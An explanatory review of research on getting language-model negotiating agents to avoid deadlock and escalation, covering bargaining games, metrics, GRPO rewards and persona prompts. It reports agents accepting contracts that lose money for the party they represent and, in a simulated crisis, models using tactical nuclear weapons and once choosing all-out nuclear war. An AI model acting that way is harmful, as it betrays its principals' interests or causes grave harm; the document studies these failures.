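# Training language-model agents toward conciliatory bargaining

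## Bargaining games, training methods and measures

Language models now negotiate for people and companies. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) gives the example of Walmart, which uses agents from the company Pactum to settle minor contracts with thousands of suppliers. Such an agent can deadlock, failing to reach an agreement that would have left both sides better off. It can also escalate, with a threat or retaliation that makes disagreement more damaging. In conciliatory bargaining, the agent tries to avoid both by making concessions and looking for terms that help both sides, but it turns down any deal that is worse than no deal.

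Researchers have tried to make language models bargain in a more conciliatory way through prompts, feedback from other models and further training, and most of the evidence comes from negotiation games. In these games, each player is told privately what the possible outcomes are worth to it, the players exchange messages for a limited number of rounds, and the result is converted into points or money. Neither player sees the other's instructions, so each may hold out for more than the other can give, which is one reason sensible parties sometimes fail to agree.

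### A sale with one price

Suppose a seller will take no less than 100 for an item and a buyer will pay no more than 140. These limits are their reservation values, the worst terms each should accept. Any price between them leaves both better off than no sale, and this range is the zone of possible agreement. At a price of 120, each gains 20. At 105, the seller gains 5 and the buyer gains 35. The joint surplus is the sum of their gains, which is 40 at every price.

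Haggling therefore only moves money between the two sides in this game, and the average joint surplus over many sales depends on which deals close. Suppose a second pair has limits of 100 and 104, which brings the total available surplus to 44. An agent that closes only the first sale realises 40, while an agent that closes only the second realises 4, although both close half their deals.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) builds a version of this game for language models. The seller posts a list price, then the two sides bargain for up to ten rounds, and either can quit. Binding offers are made through a command separate from chat, so a price mentioned in conversation doesn't count as an offer. In roughly 35% of the scenarios, the seller's minimum is higher than the buyer's maximum (140 and 100, for example), so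 no price helps both and the right result is no deal.

Those scenarios distinguish conciliatory agents from merely accommodating ones. An accommodating agent gives way to please the other side or to finish the negotiation. As a buyer with a limit of 100, it may still pay 120, leaving its owner 20 worse off than if it had walked away. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into the simulated counterpart it uses to test models. In each round, the counterpart gives up some fraction of the distance between its last offer and its limit. A seller at 130 with a limit of 100 would move to 121 if the fraction were 30%, and to 115 if it were 50%. A conciliatory stance raises the fraction and an aggressive stance lowers it, but a separate rule keeps the seller from going below 100 whatever its stance.

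Conceding quickly may not lead to more agreements. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five models. As a buyer, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded the most per round, won the smallest share of the surplus (24.3%) and closed the smallest percentage of feasible deals (86.4%). OpenAI's o3 conceded the least as a buyer, won 47.2% of the surplus and closed 98.0% of feasible deals. This is a correlation across five models, and it disappears when Gemini-2.5-Flash sells, a role in which the model closed 94.9% of feasible deals. Gemini-2.5-Flash also bargained for the fewest rounds as a buyer, so it may have lost some deals more by leaving early than by conceding. Still, the result shows that a high concession rate is not a reliable sign that an agent will avoid deadlock.

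### Several issues at once

When a negotiation covers more than price, the terms of the deal affect how much value there is to share. For example, Ana and Ben have to divide two hats and two balls. Ana values each hat at 4 points and each ball at 1, while Ben values each hat at 1 and each ball at 4. If they don't reach a deal, both get zero. The table shows every possible division, with Ana's points first and Ben's second.

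| | Ana takes no balls | Ana takes one ball | Ana takes both balls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Ana takes no hats** | 0 and 10 | 1 and 6 | 2 and 2 |
| **Ana takes one hat** | 4 and 9 | 5 and 5 | 6 and 1 |
| **Ana takes both hats** | 8 and 8 | 9 and 4 | 10 and 0 |

Splitting everything evenly, which looks like the natural compromise, gives Ana and Ben 5 points each. If Ana then trades her ball for Ben's hat, each of them has 8. The even split was a fair agreement, but it wasted 6 of the 16 points available. In this kind of trade, which negotiation researchers call logrolling, each side gives up what it values less to gain what it values more. Two very agreeable agents can miss the trade, because finding it requires one of them to ask what the other wants or work it out from the offers.

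Trained people also fall short of the maximum joint surplus. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), 23 pairs of business school students negotiated a job offer with several terms and realised 87.4% of the maximum on average. Two copies of GPT-5 reached 96.0% in the same exercise, and two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 75.4%.

### The rules of Deal or No Deal

Several of the training experiments use a game of this kind called Deal or No Deal, which Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Deal or No Deal?*. The players see a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the three types of item, set so that the whole pool is worth 10 points to that player. Every type is worth something to at least one player, and at least one type is worth something to both, so they cannot both score 10.

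The players take turns sending messages in ordinary language. When one player marks that they have a deal, both separately enter the division they think they agreed on. If the entries match, each player scores the value of the items they receive. Both score zero if the entries conflict or if the players stop without agreement, which they may do after ten turns. Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues between people playing the game, of which 80.1% ended in agreement.

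No bundle of items in the game is worth less than zero, so no agreement is worse than no deal. Experiments with the game therefore cannot reveal whether an agent would accept a ruinous contract.

An agent also scores zero whether it refuses to agree or fills in the form wrongly. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) found that GPT-3.5 playing against itself reached a valid agreement in only 6.8% of games before training, mostly because the two copies failed to submit matching proposals. When an agent starts with so few valid agreements, much of any increase may come from filling in the form correctly, with no change in its willingness to compromise.

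The versions also differ in how players close a deal. In Liao and colleagues' version, one player ends the conversation by submitting a private proposal, and the other must then submit its own. In *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025), one player writes out a full division and the other explicitly accepts it, which leaves less room for accidental mismatches. Agreement rates from the different versions are not directly comparable.

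### What the measures count

The deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement, is the most direct measure of deadlock if a good deal was possible every time. Where no good deal was possible, a higher rate is worse. In the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, GPT-4.1 as a seller accepted a loss-making price in 11.5% of the no-overlap scenarios when o3 was the buyer, and a pooled deal rate would include these failures as successes. Liang and Xu had nine models bargain over quantities and payments in a supply chain. The models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations, yet in the weakest group of models 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one of the parties. Reporting scenarios with and without a possible good deal separately, and counting deals beyond either side's limit, would reveal such failures. Zhu and colleagues also used a negotiation with no possible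 deal to screen models, dropping those that did not reliably walk away.

Joint surplus is the total gain of both parties compared with no deal. Dividing it by the largest total available makes scenarios comparable. The even split of hats and balls, for example, scores 10/16, or 62.5%. Joint surplus reflects both deadlock and missed trades, which makes it the best single measure for conciliatory bargaining, but it doesn't measure how the gain is divided. If Ana takes everything, the total is 10 points, the same as for the even split. In the price example, a sale at 150 means the seller gains 50 and the buyer loses 10, so the total is still 40. A model that persuades its counterpart to accept a loss can therefore still get the maximum score.

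Plain joint surplus also ignores time. The agents that Liang and Xu tested captured 95.4% of the attainable surplus if delay costs nothing, but they took 2.98 rounds on average where the theoretical benchmark takes 1.25. Under the discount rates built into the game, the delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the attainable surplus. (Liang and Xu treat the discounting as a stress test. Software agents exchange messages quickly, and the real cost of a few extra rounds could be far smaller.)

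Surplus share is the fraction of the joint surplus that one party captures. A buyer who pays 105 in the price example has a share of 35/40, or 87.5%. Researchers usually average it over completed deals only, which overstates the performance of an agent that rarely completes any. A buyer who gets 87.5% in one sale out of ten earns an average of 3.5 per negotiation, while a buyer who splits the surplus evenly every time earns 20. Multiplying the average share by the deal rate gives the average over all negotiations, with failures counted as zero. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini closed 52.2% of feasible deals and took 36.3% of the surplus in those, for an overall share of 18.9%.

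Zhang and colleagues use the same data to argue that deal rate hides differences in how much of the surplus each model captures. Twelve of their thirteen models closed at least 95% of feasible deals, but their overall share of the surplus ranged from 52% to 69%. This is a fair complaint for a company choosing a purchasing agent, but it matters much less for conciliation, because any surplus an agent doesn't capture in a one-price deal goes to the other side. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which captured 52%, had the highest deal rate (99.9%) and probably created as much joint surplus as the model that captured the largest share.

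An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change could help one party without hurting the other. The even split of hats and balls fails this test, since both players prefer the trade. Five of the nine divisions in the table pass, including the one where Ana takes everything, so Pareto optimality guarantees neither fairness nor a large total. In a pure price negotiation, it can't be used to rank deals, because every price in the zone is Pareto optimal.

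Pareto-optimality rates also depend on which games are counted. Lewis and colleagues count only those that end in agreement, so an agent can score well by closing a few easy deals and abandoning the rest. Their human players reached Pareto-optimal divisions in 76.9% of agreements, or about 62% of all dialogues. Agents can also agree often but reach many inefficient deals. After training, the models of Liao and colleagues reached agreement with their own copies in 96.4% of games, and 46.0% of outcomes were Pareto optimal.

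### Learning from transcripts and from rewards

A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one of the likely ones. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples. Developers collect transcripts of negotiations and split each one into pairs, each containing the conversation so far and the next message. They then adjust the model's weights to make the recorded message more probable given that conversation. Bergemann and colleagues used transcripts of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, negotiating with itself. A typical transcript had five to ten turns and gave them five to ten training examples. The training objective does not depend on how good the deal was, so if the negotiators in the transcripts hold out for high prices,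 the model learns to do the same. Developers can take results into account indirectly by keeping only the transcripts of negotiations that ended well.

Reinforcement learning uses the results directly. The model negotiates, a program computes a reward from the outcome, and an update makes the messages from better-rewarded negotiations more probable. Everything then depends on what the reward counts. Liao and colleagues write it as

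reward = own score + λ × partner's score

with λ anywhere between −1 and 1. At λ = 0 this is an own-gain reward, at λ = 1 it counts the joint total, and at λ = −1 one player's gain is the other's loss. Take Ana's two best-looking deals in the table, 8 and 8 or 9 and 4. An own-gain reward prefers the second, by 9 to 8. A joint reward prefers the first, by 16 to 13. Neither reward mentions politeness, threats or concessions, so any conciliatory manner that appears has to earn its place by raising the score.

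The reward normally comes only at the end of the negotiation, so the training method needs a way to assign credit to earlier messages. Jiang and colleagues train a second model to predict, from the conversation so far, how much reward a reply will eventually lead to, and they use its predictions to score individual replies. They also reduce the reward by 10% for each additional turn, so a deal struck on the fifth turn is worth about 66% of the same deal struck on the first. This gives the agent a reason to settle quickly that is unrelated to the other side's interests.

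Training a model to negotiate through reinforcement learning requires a partner, and in self-play that partner is a copy of the model. Liao and colleagues combined self-play with filtered imitation. They had GPT-3.5 play 500 games against itself, fine-tuned it on the dialogues with above-average rewards, and repeated the cycle up to ten times. In theory, self-play is guaranteed to find an optimal strategy in some purely competitive games, but not in games where the players also need to cooperate. In those games, two copies can settle into habits that work only with each other. Lewis and colleagues found that when both copies kept learning, their language drifted away from human language, so they froze one and trained the other against it. Bergemann and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a fixed opponent at this stage instead of self-play.

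### GRPO with numbers

Much of the recent work uses a reinforcement learning method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. Older methods train a second large model to estimate how much reward to expect in a given situation. GRPO gets that estimate by having the model attempt the same task several times and taking the average. For a negotiation the steps are:

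1. Fix one scenario, with the same item and the same limits.
2. Let the model negotiate it several times. Each attempt is a rollout.
3. Compute the reward r of each rollout, and the mean m and standard deviation σ of the group.
4. Give each rollout an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / σ.
5. Make the tokens that the model wrote in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable, and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. A cap limits how much any one update can do, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

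In the earlier sale, with limits of 100 and 140, suppose the trained model is the buyer and its reward is its share of the surplus. In four negotiations, it buys at 110, 120 and 130, and once gets no deal. The rewards are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.28. The advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

The purchase at 130 left both sides better off, but GRPO pushes the model away from it because the model did better in other attempts. If the reward is joint surplus instead, the three sales each earn 40 and the deadlock earns zero, so each sale has an advantage of +0.58 and the deadlock has −1.73. The model then learns to close a sale, but not to prefer one price over another.

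An own-gain reward can also teach a model to close deals, if the model starts out bad enough at it. If the other three attempts had failed, the purchase at 130 would have been the only success in its group, with an advantage of +1.73. So the same reward may first teach a weak negotiator to make deals and later to hold out for better ones. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that scenario. Jiang and colleagues note that their method needs a starting model that already reaches some agreements.

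Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gain, so a lone success gets +1.73 whether the buyer captured 25% of the surplus or 5%. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) notes that, more generally, the division gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. It proposes dropping the division and using rᵢ − m alone, a correction the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also sets out. The two lone successes would then score 0.19 and 0.04.

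No formula helps if good and bad outcomes earn the same reward. Bergemann and colleagues gave zero for the outcome both when the agent walked away and when it accepted a loss. Suppose the seller's minimum is 140 and the buyer's maximum is 100, and in four rollouts the buyer walks away twice and pays 120 twice. All four outcomes earn zero, so that part of the reward does not steer the buyer away from the bad purchases. If each purchase instead earns a penalty of 20, the amount the buyer lost, the advantages become +1 for each walk-away and −1 for each purchase. Bergemann and colleagues recommend a penalty of this kind for future training.

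## How often untrained models deadlock or escalate

Training can only remove failures that would otherwise have happened, so a training result means little unless we know how often untrained models fail. "Untrained" here means not trained on negotiation. Every commercial chat model has still been trained more generally to follow instructions and give answers that people like, and this affects how it cooperates.

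Recent models rarely deadlock when haggling over price. When a deal has many terms, they deadlock more often and waste value in the deals they close. In simulated nuclear crises, they escalate in almost every game, although the rules of the simulation probably explain much of that.

### Price haggling

In the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, each of the five models negotiated with every model, including itself, as both buyer and seller. All pairs used the same 600 listings, and in 400 of them some price suited both sides. Deal rates on those 400 ran from 86% to 98%, depending on which model was the buyer, and averaged about 94%. A training method that removed every deadlock would raise the average by about six points. These rates are for models whose prompts included advice on opening offers, concessions and when to walk away.

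Bergemann and colleagues attribute the small surplus share and low deal rate of Gemini-2.5-Flash, the most accommodating buyer, to price discrimination, which means charging each buyer according to what it is willing to pay. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs, but o3 then lowered its price faster than any of them. A stubborn buyer could wait for a low price and a pliable one would settle at a high price, but both would buy. In their explanation, a buyer that concedes quickly shows the seller how much it will pay, so the seller has no reason to lower its price.

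This explains the small surplus share well, but not the lost deals. A buyer that moves quickly towards its limit should reach a price the seller can accept sooner. Early exits remain the likelier cause. Bergemann and colleagues also calculated concession rates from completed deals only, so the rates don't describe failed negotiations. Sellers showed the opposite pattern, with o3 conceding the most and closing the most deals, and Gemini-2.5-Pro conceding slowly and closing the fewest (91.7%). Nobody tested the effect of concessions by varying them in one model while holding everything else fixed, so the cause remains unsettled.

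The deal rate also depends on the scenarios. When the buyer's limit is low, the zone of possible agreement tends to be narrow, and a clumsy negotiator can fail to reach a deal. Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 80% of feasible deals in the second-lowest fifth of buyer limits, compared with 90% in the highest fifth, while o3 closed between 97% and 99% in every fifth. Choosing scenarios with wider zones can therefore make the same model look better at avoiding deadlock.

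Newer models do better still, at least against an easier opponent. TERMS-Bench (Zhang et al.) puts each model through 1,800 negotiations with a simulated counterpart. GPT-5.5 closed 99.2% of feasible deals, Claude Opus 4.7 98.2% and Gemini-3.1-Pro 99.7%. Of the thirteen models, only Qwen3.6-Plus made deals when no good one existed, and it did so in 0.17% of those cases.

However, closing deals with this counterpart doesn't take much skill. Zhang and colleagues also tested simple rules that concede a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer. The 30% rule closed 99.9% of feasible deals, and even the 1% rule closed 92.2%. Since the counterpart generally keeps conceding, an agent can concede very little and wait. GPT-4o-mini still deadlocked in almost half of feasible negotiations, far more often than the 1% rule.

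Small and old models therefore have much more room to improve than current ones. A large gain on a model like GPT-3.5, which rarely reached a valid agreement with a copy of itself before training, may only bring it to the level of a newer untrained model.

### Value lost in deals that close

In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, only the buyer knows how strong demand is. Across 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, the pairs almost always agreed, but they missed 4.6% of the attainable surplus before counting the cost of delay. Failed negotiations can account for only about one percentage point of that loss. Most of the rest was presumably lost to contracts for the wrong quantity, since the payment only transfers money between the two sides.

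The theoretical benchmark in these negotiations is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes the best offers it can given its beliefs about the other and revises those beliefs sensibly as offers arrive. The models bargained for longer than equilibrium players would, but the strongest group of models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 against 2.75) and captured more of the undiscounted surplus (98.9% against 91.0%). Some of the extra rounds were probably spent usefully, searching for a better contract. Training that rewards speed could therefore improve the score on delay while lowering the quality of the deals.

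The losses grow with more terms. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and interior. They set each side's reservation value at its worst permitted contract, so practically any contract within both sides' ranges was better than no deal, and every failure was a real deadlock. Between 5% and 22% of negotiations failed, depending on the condition.

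The conditions differed mainly in what each side knew. Sometimes the prompt gave an agent a ranked list of the other side's priorities, which should make it easier to find trades like a hat for a ball. The agents read the lists correctly and often named the other side's priorities early on in their written reasoning, but they then tended to give the other side what it wanted without asking for anything in return. When the two sides preferred different options on a term such as the interior or the warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers that gave way on the car model or the interior got essentially the same price as sellers that did not. The final price was far more closely related to the first price mentioned than to how much either side cared about price.

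Telling only the seller about the buyer's priorities made the buyer better off and the seller worse off. On a scale where each side scores 0 at its walk-away point and 1 at its ideal contract, the two sides' combined score in completed deals rose from 1.10 to 1.12. But the share of negotiations that failed also rose, from 13% to 22%. If failed negotiations count as zero, the average combined score fell from about 0.95 to 0.87.

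Cosentino and colleagues also tried a template that made both agents state a concession and a demand before each offer. It had no measurable effect on efficiency, and failures among informed agents rose from 13% to 20%. Neither increase in deadlock is reliable, because each condition had only 100 negotiations and the same uninformed set-up produced 13% failures in one experiment and 5% in the other. The unreciprocated concessions are better evidence because they appear across the conditions.

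| Setting | Feasible negotiations that ended without a deal |
| --- | --- |
| Price, five models against each other | 2–14%, depending on the buyer |
| Price, simulated counterpart | 0.1–5% for twelve models, 48% for GPT-4o-mini |
| Quantity and payment in a supply chain | 1.1% |
| Ten terms of a car sale | 5–22%, depending on the condition |

For current models, then, the larger opportunity in peaceful bargaining is to find better deals.

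### Escalation in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) puts GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in a crisis game as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts the opponent's next move, announces an intention and then chooses an action, which need not match the announcement. Both sides act at the same time, choosing from 30 options that range from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. The models see the options as verbal descriptions without numbers. Eight of the options involve a concession, even if only a symbolic gesture of restraint.

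In 21 games, no model ever chose any of the eight options. The mildest action any model chose was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, and opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini 3 Flash chose it and twice because a rule simulating accidents moved GPT-5.2's choice further up the escalation ladder.

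By this count there is a lot of room to reduce escalation, but a less escalatory model may not play the game better. Territory moves towards the side that takes the more escalatory action, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins outright. One side's gain is always the other's loss. A game can end in conquest, surrender, mutual destruction or a decision on territory when time runs out, but not in a negotiated settlement. There is no zone of possible agreement, so a concession mostly loses ground.

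The briefings also discouraged compromise. The model was told in one scenario that allies would defect if the leader backed down, in another that whoever controlled more territory at the deadline would win everything, and in a third that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. A model that never conceded under these instructions may have been generally unwilling to compromise, or it may have done what the prompt described as necessary.

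Payne responds to a related criticism that the Cold War flavour of the scenarios primed the models to behave as they did. His main answer is that the three models behaved very differently under the same framing. GPT-5.2, for example, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline, while Claude Sonnet 4 escalated heavily in both. This is a reasonable defence of the differences between models, but not of the lack of concessions, which was common to all three, as one would expect if the set-up caused it. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the effect of time pressure is hard to isolate because the games with deadlines used different scenarios.

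The simulation had no human players for comparison. Payne cites an earlier exercise in which Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive.

One game suggests that less escalation was possible even under Payne's rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, the two copies played 40 turns and never did more than hint that they were considering nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 showed the same restraint against the other two models and lost all four games without a deadline. Training one side to hold back may therefore only make it easier to exploit, unless its opponent also holds back or it can respond to aggression.

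### What general training does to cooperation

Researchers can test whether models pass up joint gains by having them play social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates. In a typical prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Most of these games allow no conversation or binding agreement, so they measure willingness to cooperate more than bargaining skill.

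Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *COOPSHIFT*, used seven dilemmas to test how general training affects this willingness. For each of seven families of small open models, they tested a base model trained only to predict text, the same model after supervised fine-tuning, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last forty.

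General training mostly lowered cooperation in long games. In one dilemma, players can give up some of their own payoff to give two others a larger benefit. At the most favourable payoffs and with forty rounds visible, the base models gave 54% of the time, the fine-tuned models 16% and the fully trained models 12%. Going from two visible rounds to forty also lowered cooperation more after training, by about 1 point in the base models, 8 points after fine-tuning and 11 points after the last stage. Liu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which one copy stops cooperating after a defection, the other sees this and stops too, and neither readily starts again. That would be a mild form of the retaliation that drives escalation, though they did not test the mechanism directly.

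Comparisons with the base models are hard to interpret, however. In the giving game, the base models gave 53% to 54% of the time whether giving was very worthwhile or barely so, which is close to chance. Part of the fall in cooperation may therefore come from models starting to respond to incentives. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters.

Larger commercial models vary widely in how often they cooperate, with no common trend. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. Cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37% for people playing a single round. Over successive generations, the rate rose from 8.3% to 56.8% for Google's models but fell from 50.3% to 1.5% for OpenAI's small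 models, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Developers' training choices seem to matter more than whether a model has had general training, but outsiders can't see those choices and can't tell from this comparison which ones are responsible.

Cooperation in these games does not reliably predict behaviour elsewhere. Affonso found that models that often cooperated did not demand less when dividing a sum of money. GPT-4o-mini cooperated in about half of its prisoner's dilemma choices, yet it was by far the most prone to deadlock in TERMS-Bench. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest cooperation rate of Google's models, but it was the only model in Payne's simulation to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately. Researchers who train a model to bargain therefore need to test that exact version themselves before training it, in each kind of game where they hope to show an improvement.

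## Prompting models to be cooperative

The easiest way to make a model more conciliatory is to instruct it to be. A researcher can run the same model through the same scenarios twice, changing one sentence of the instructions, and attribute any reliable difference in the results to that sentence. So prompting is also a natural baseline for training. Researchers have compared trained agents with agents prompted to play tit for tat (cooperate first, then copy the other side's last move), and have compared fine-tuning to cooperative prompting in a social dilemma called the Red-Black Game. Others supplement the instructions with feedback between rounds.

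A model can be prompted to adopt a personality, care about the other side's payoff, or think about the other side's interests before each offer. Assigning personalities has changed deal rates the most, though often because agreeable agents give more away. Guided reasoning helped some older models reach deals, but there is little evidence that thinking about the other side's interests was the reason.

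### Warmth and dominance in the MIT competition

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited people to write prompts for negotiating agents and had the agents bargain with each other. The 278 participants came from more than 40 countries, and their agents took part in 180,098 negotiations. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their prompts. In the final round, each agent negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. The same prompt had to work for either side.

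GPT-4.5 then rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both.

Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals. Across all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal, they also gained more for themselves and created more joint value in the two contract negotiations. Among completed deals only, they earned fewer points than colder agents, and their advantage in joint value disappeared. So warmth helped by preventing deadlock, with no sign that it led to better contracts. Dominant agents claimed more value in price negotiations but reached fewer deals.

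The benefit may be smaller for newer models. GPT-4o-mini deadlocked in almost half of feasible negotiations in TERMS-Bench, so a prompt that got it to close deals could prevent many failures. The competition also compared whole prompts written by different people. Someone who writes "be friendly" may also write "never leave without a deal", and a warmth rating can't separate the effects of the two instructions.

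### Cooperative and competitive personas

In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) had copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash haggle over twelve items from Craigslist listings, changing only the persona. They told cooperative buyers to value a quick deal that works for both sides and to concede readily. They told headstrong buyers to hold to their target price and to concede slowly, and only to avoid losing the deal. Neutral buyers got no such instruction. They ran the experiment in English and Korean, then repeated it with Qwen3.7 Flash. The table shows how often each kind of buyer reached a deal.

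| Buyer | Gemini, English | Gemini, Korean | Qwen, English | Qwen, Korean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% | 48.6% | 63.9% |
| Neutral | 25.0% | 73.6% | 22.2% | 36.1% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% | 33.3% | 45.8% |

For Gemini in English, the cooperative persona almost eliminated failed negotiations, but it also led buyers to pay more. When the seller was in no hurry, the average price was 94% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. With targets of $80 and $100, that would be about $99.

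The targets also make these deal rates hard to interpret, because Eom and Khandwekar gave neither side a separate reservation value. Neutral buyers in English often treated the target as a hard limit and walked away. They were right to leave if it was a limit, in which case the cooperative buyers accepted losses, but they gave up good deals if it was only an aspiration. Headstrong buyers closed more deals than neutral ones in English, probably because their instructions mentioned conceding to save a deal. Telling the neutral buyers that their target was flexible might have produced much of the increase in deals seen with the cooperative persona.

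The persona's effect also varied with the model and the language. Eom and Khandwekar translated the instructions along with the conversation, which may have made the instructions slightly stronger or weaker, so they can't separate that effect from the effect of negotiating in Korean.

The advantage of a cooperative persona is less obvious when the price limits are explicit. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) ran 1,737 negotiations in which the item cost the seller 40 and the buyer would pay at most 60, so a deal that benefited both sides was always possible. They used six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and seven personas, one of them a control with no particular personality.

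| Persona | Average price as seller | Draws as seller | Average price as buyer | Draws as buyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative | 43.9 | 3% | 52.4 | 9% |
| Altruistic | 43.6 | 8% | 52.3 | 9% |
| Control | 47.5 | 9% | 51.0 | 8% |
| Desperate | 47.5 | 5% | 46.7 | 3% |
| Selfish | 51.6 | 5% | 49.0 | 4% |
| Cunning | 55.1 | 5% | 47.0 | 2% |
| Competitive | 56.0 | 4% | 46.4 | 4% |

Cooperative agents got worse prices than the control in both roles. They had fewer draws as sellers but not as buyers, while competitive agents had few draws in either role.

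The draws are also ambiguous. Jeon and colleagues count a negotiation without a deal as a draw, but they also call a price of exactly 50 a tie and list an average price of exactly 50 for draws, so some of the cooperative agents' draws may be even splits. They conclude that competitive and cunning traits are an advantage in negotiation, but they measure winning by which side of 50 the price falls on. The joint surplus is 20 at any price, so this conclusion has no bearing on whether those traits create more value.

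An older experiment shows how much the choice of game matters. Noh and Chang (2024), in *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, ran 1,500 simulations with GPT-4-turbo, giving each agent a high or low level of one of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agents reached a deal in 64.3% of the 1,000 games where they divided $100 and in 89.0% of the 500 games where they divided apples, bananas and crepes. In both versions, neither side got anything without a deal.

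The second game had an easy trade, because each side's most valuable food was the other's least valuable. An even split was worth $30 to each agent, but each got $40 if one took all the crepes, the other took all the apples and they shared the bananas. The ten-term car sale by Cosentino and colleagues also added complexity, but without such a neat match of preferences, and their agents deadlocked in up to 22% of negotiations. More issues probably help when they make a good trade easy to find, and otherwise give the agents more to disagree about.

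Agreeable agents in Noh and Chang's games reached more deals and had higher average payoffs, but others could exploit them. When a disagreeable agent and an agreeable one agreed on how to divide the $100, the disagreeable agent kept $67 on average if it made the first offer and $59 if it moved second. Their payoffs were much closer in the food game. Agents also refused the final offer in 64 of the 130 food games that reached the last round, even though refusing earned them nothing.

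### Concern for the other side's payoff

A word like "cooperative" covers both a manner and a goal. A more precise prompt can specify how much the other side's payoff should count. Psychologists call this weight a person's social value orientation. In a standard test, the person makes six choices between ways of dividing points with someone else. If the choices give the person S points on average and the other participant O points, the orientation is the angle

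arctan((O − 50) / (S − 50))

Someone who averages 80 points for both themselves and the other has an angle of 45°, and someone who averages 92 for themselves and 50 for the other has an angle of 0°. Angles between about 22° and 57° count as cooperative, and those between about −12° and 22° as individualistic. Higher angles are altruistic and lower ones competitive. The angle plays roughly the same role as λ, the weight on the partner's score in the reward used by Liao and colleagues.

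*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to steer eight models in the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to take or pass, while a pot that starts at 40 points grows by 40 each turn. Taking ends the game and gives the player who takes 75% of the pot and the other player 25%. Taking on the first turn gives 30 and 10, while taking on the sixth gives 180 and 60. Both players gain if the game goes on, but each would like to take just before the other does. Selfish players who reason backwards from the last turn should therefore take on the first turn.

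Saponara and colleagues put a real participant's six choices and the resulting angle into the prompt, and told the model to act accordingly. Models given higher angles generally passed more often, except on the last turn of a version in which a final pass leaves both players with nothing.

However, Saponara and colleagues measured how closely models matched human behaviour, comparing each model's probability of taking at each turn with that of human players. Steering reduced the average error by 25% in the version with the zero ending, and by 36% in a version where a final pass splits the pot evenly. A model can score badly on this measure by cooperating more than people do. Without steering, GPT-5.1 passed at every turn of the even-split version, which is good for the pair but more uniform than human play.

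The experiment shows that models can turn a numerical description of concern for others into broadly matching choices. It can't show whether the same prompt would raise deal rates, because the game has no offers, conversation or deadlock. The models also didn't play against a live partner, and they answered separately for each turn.

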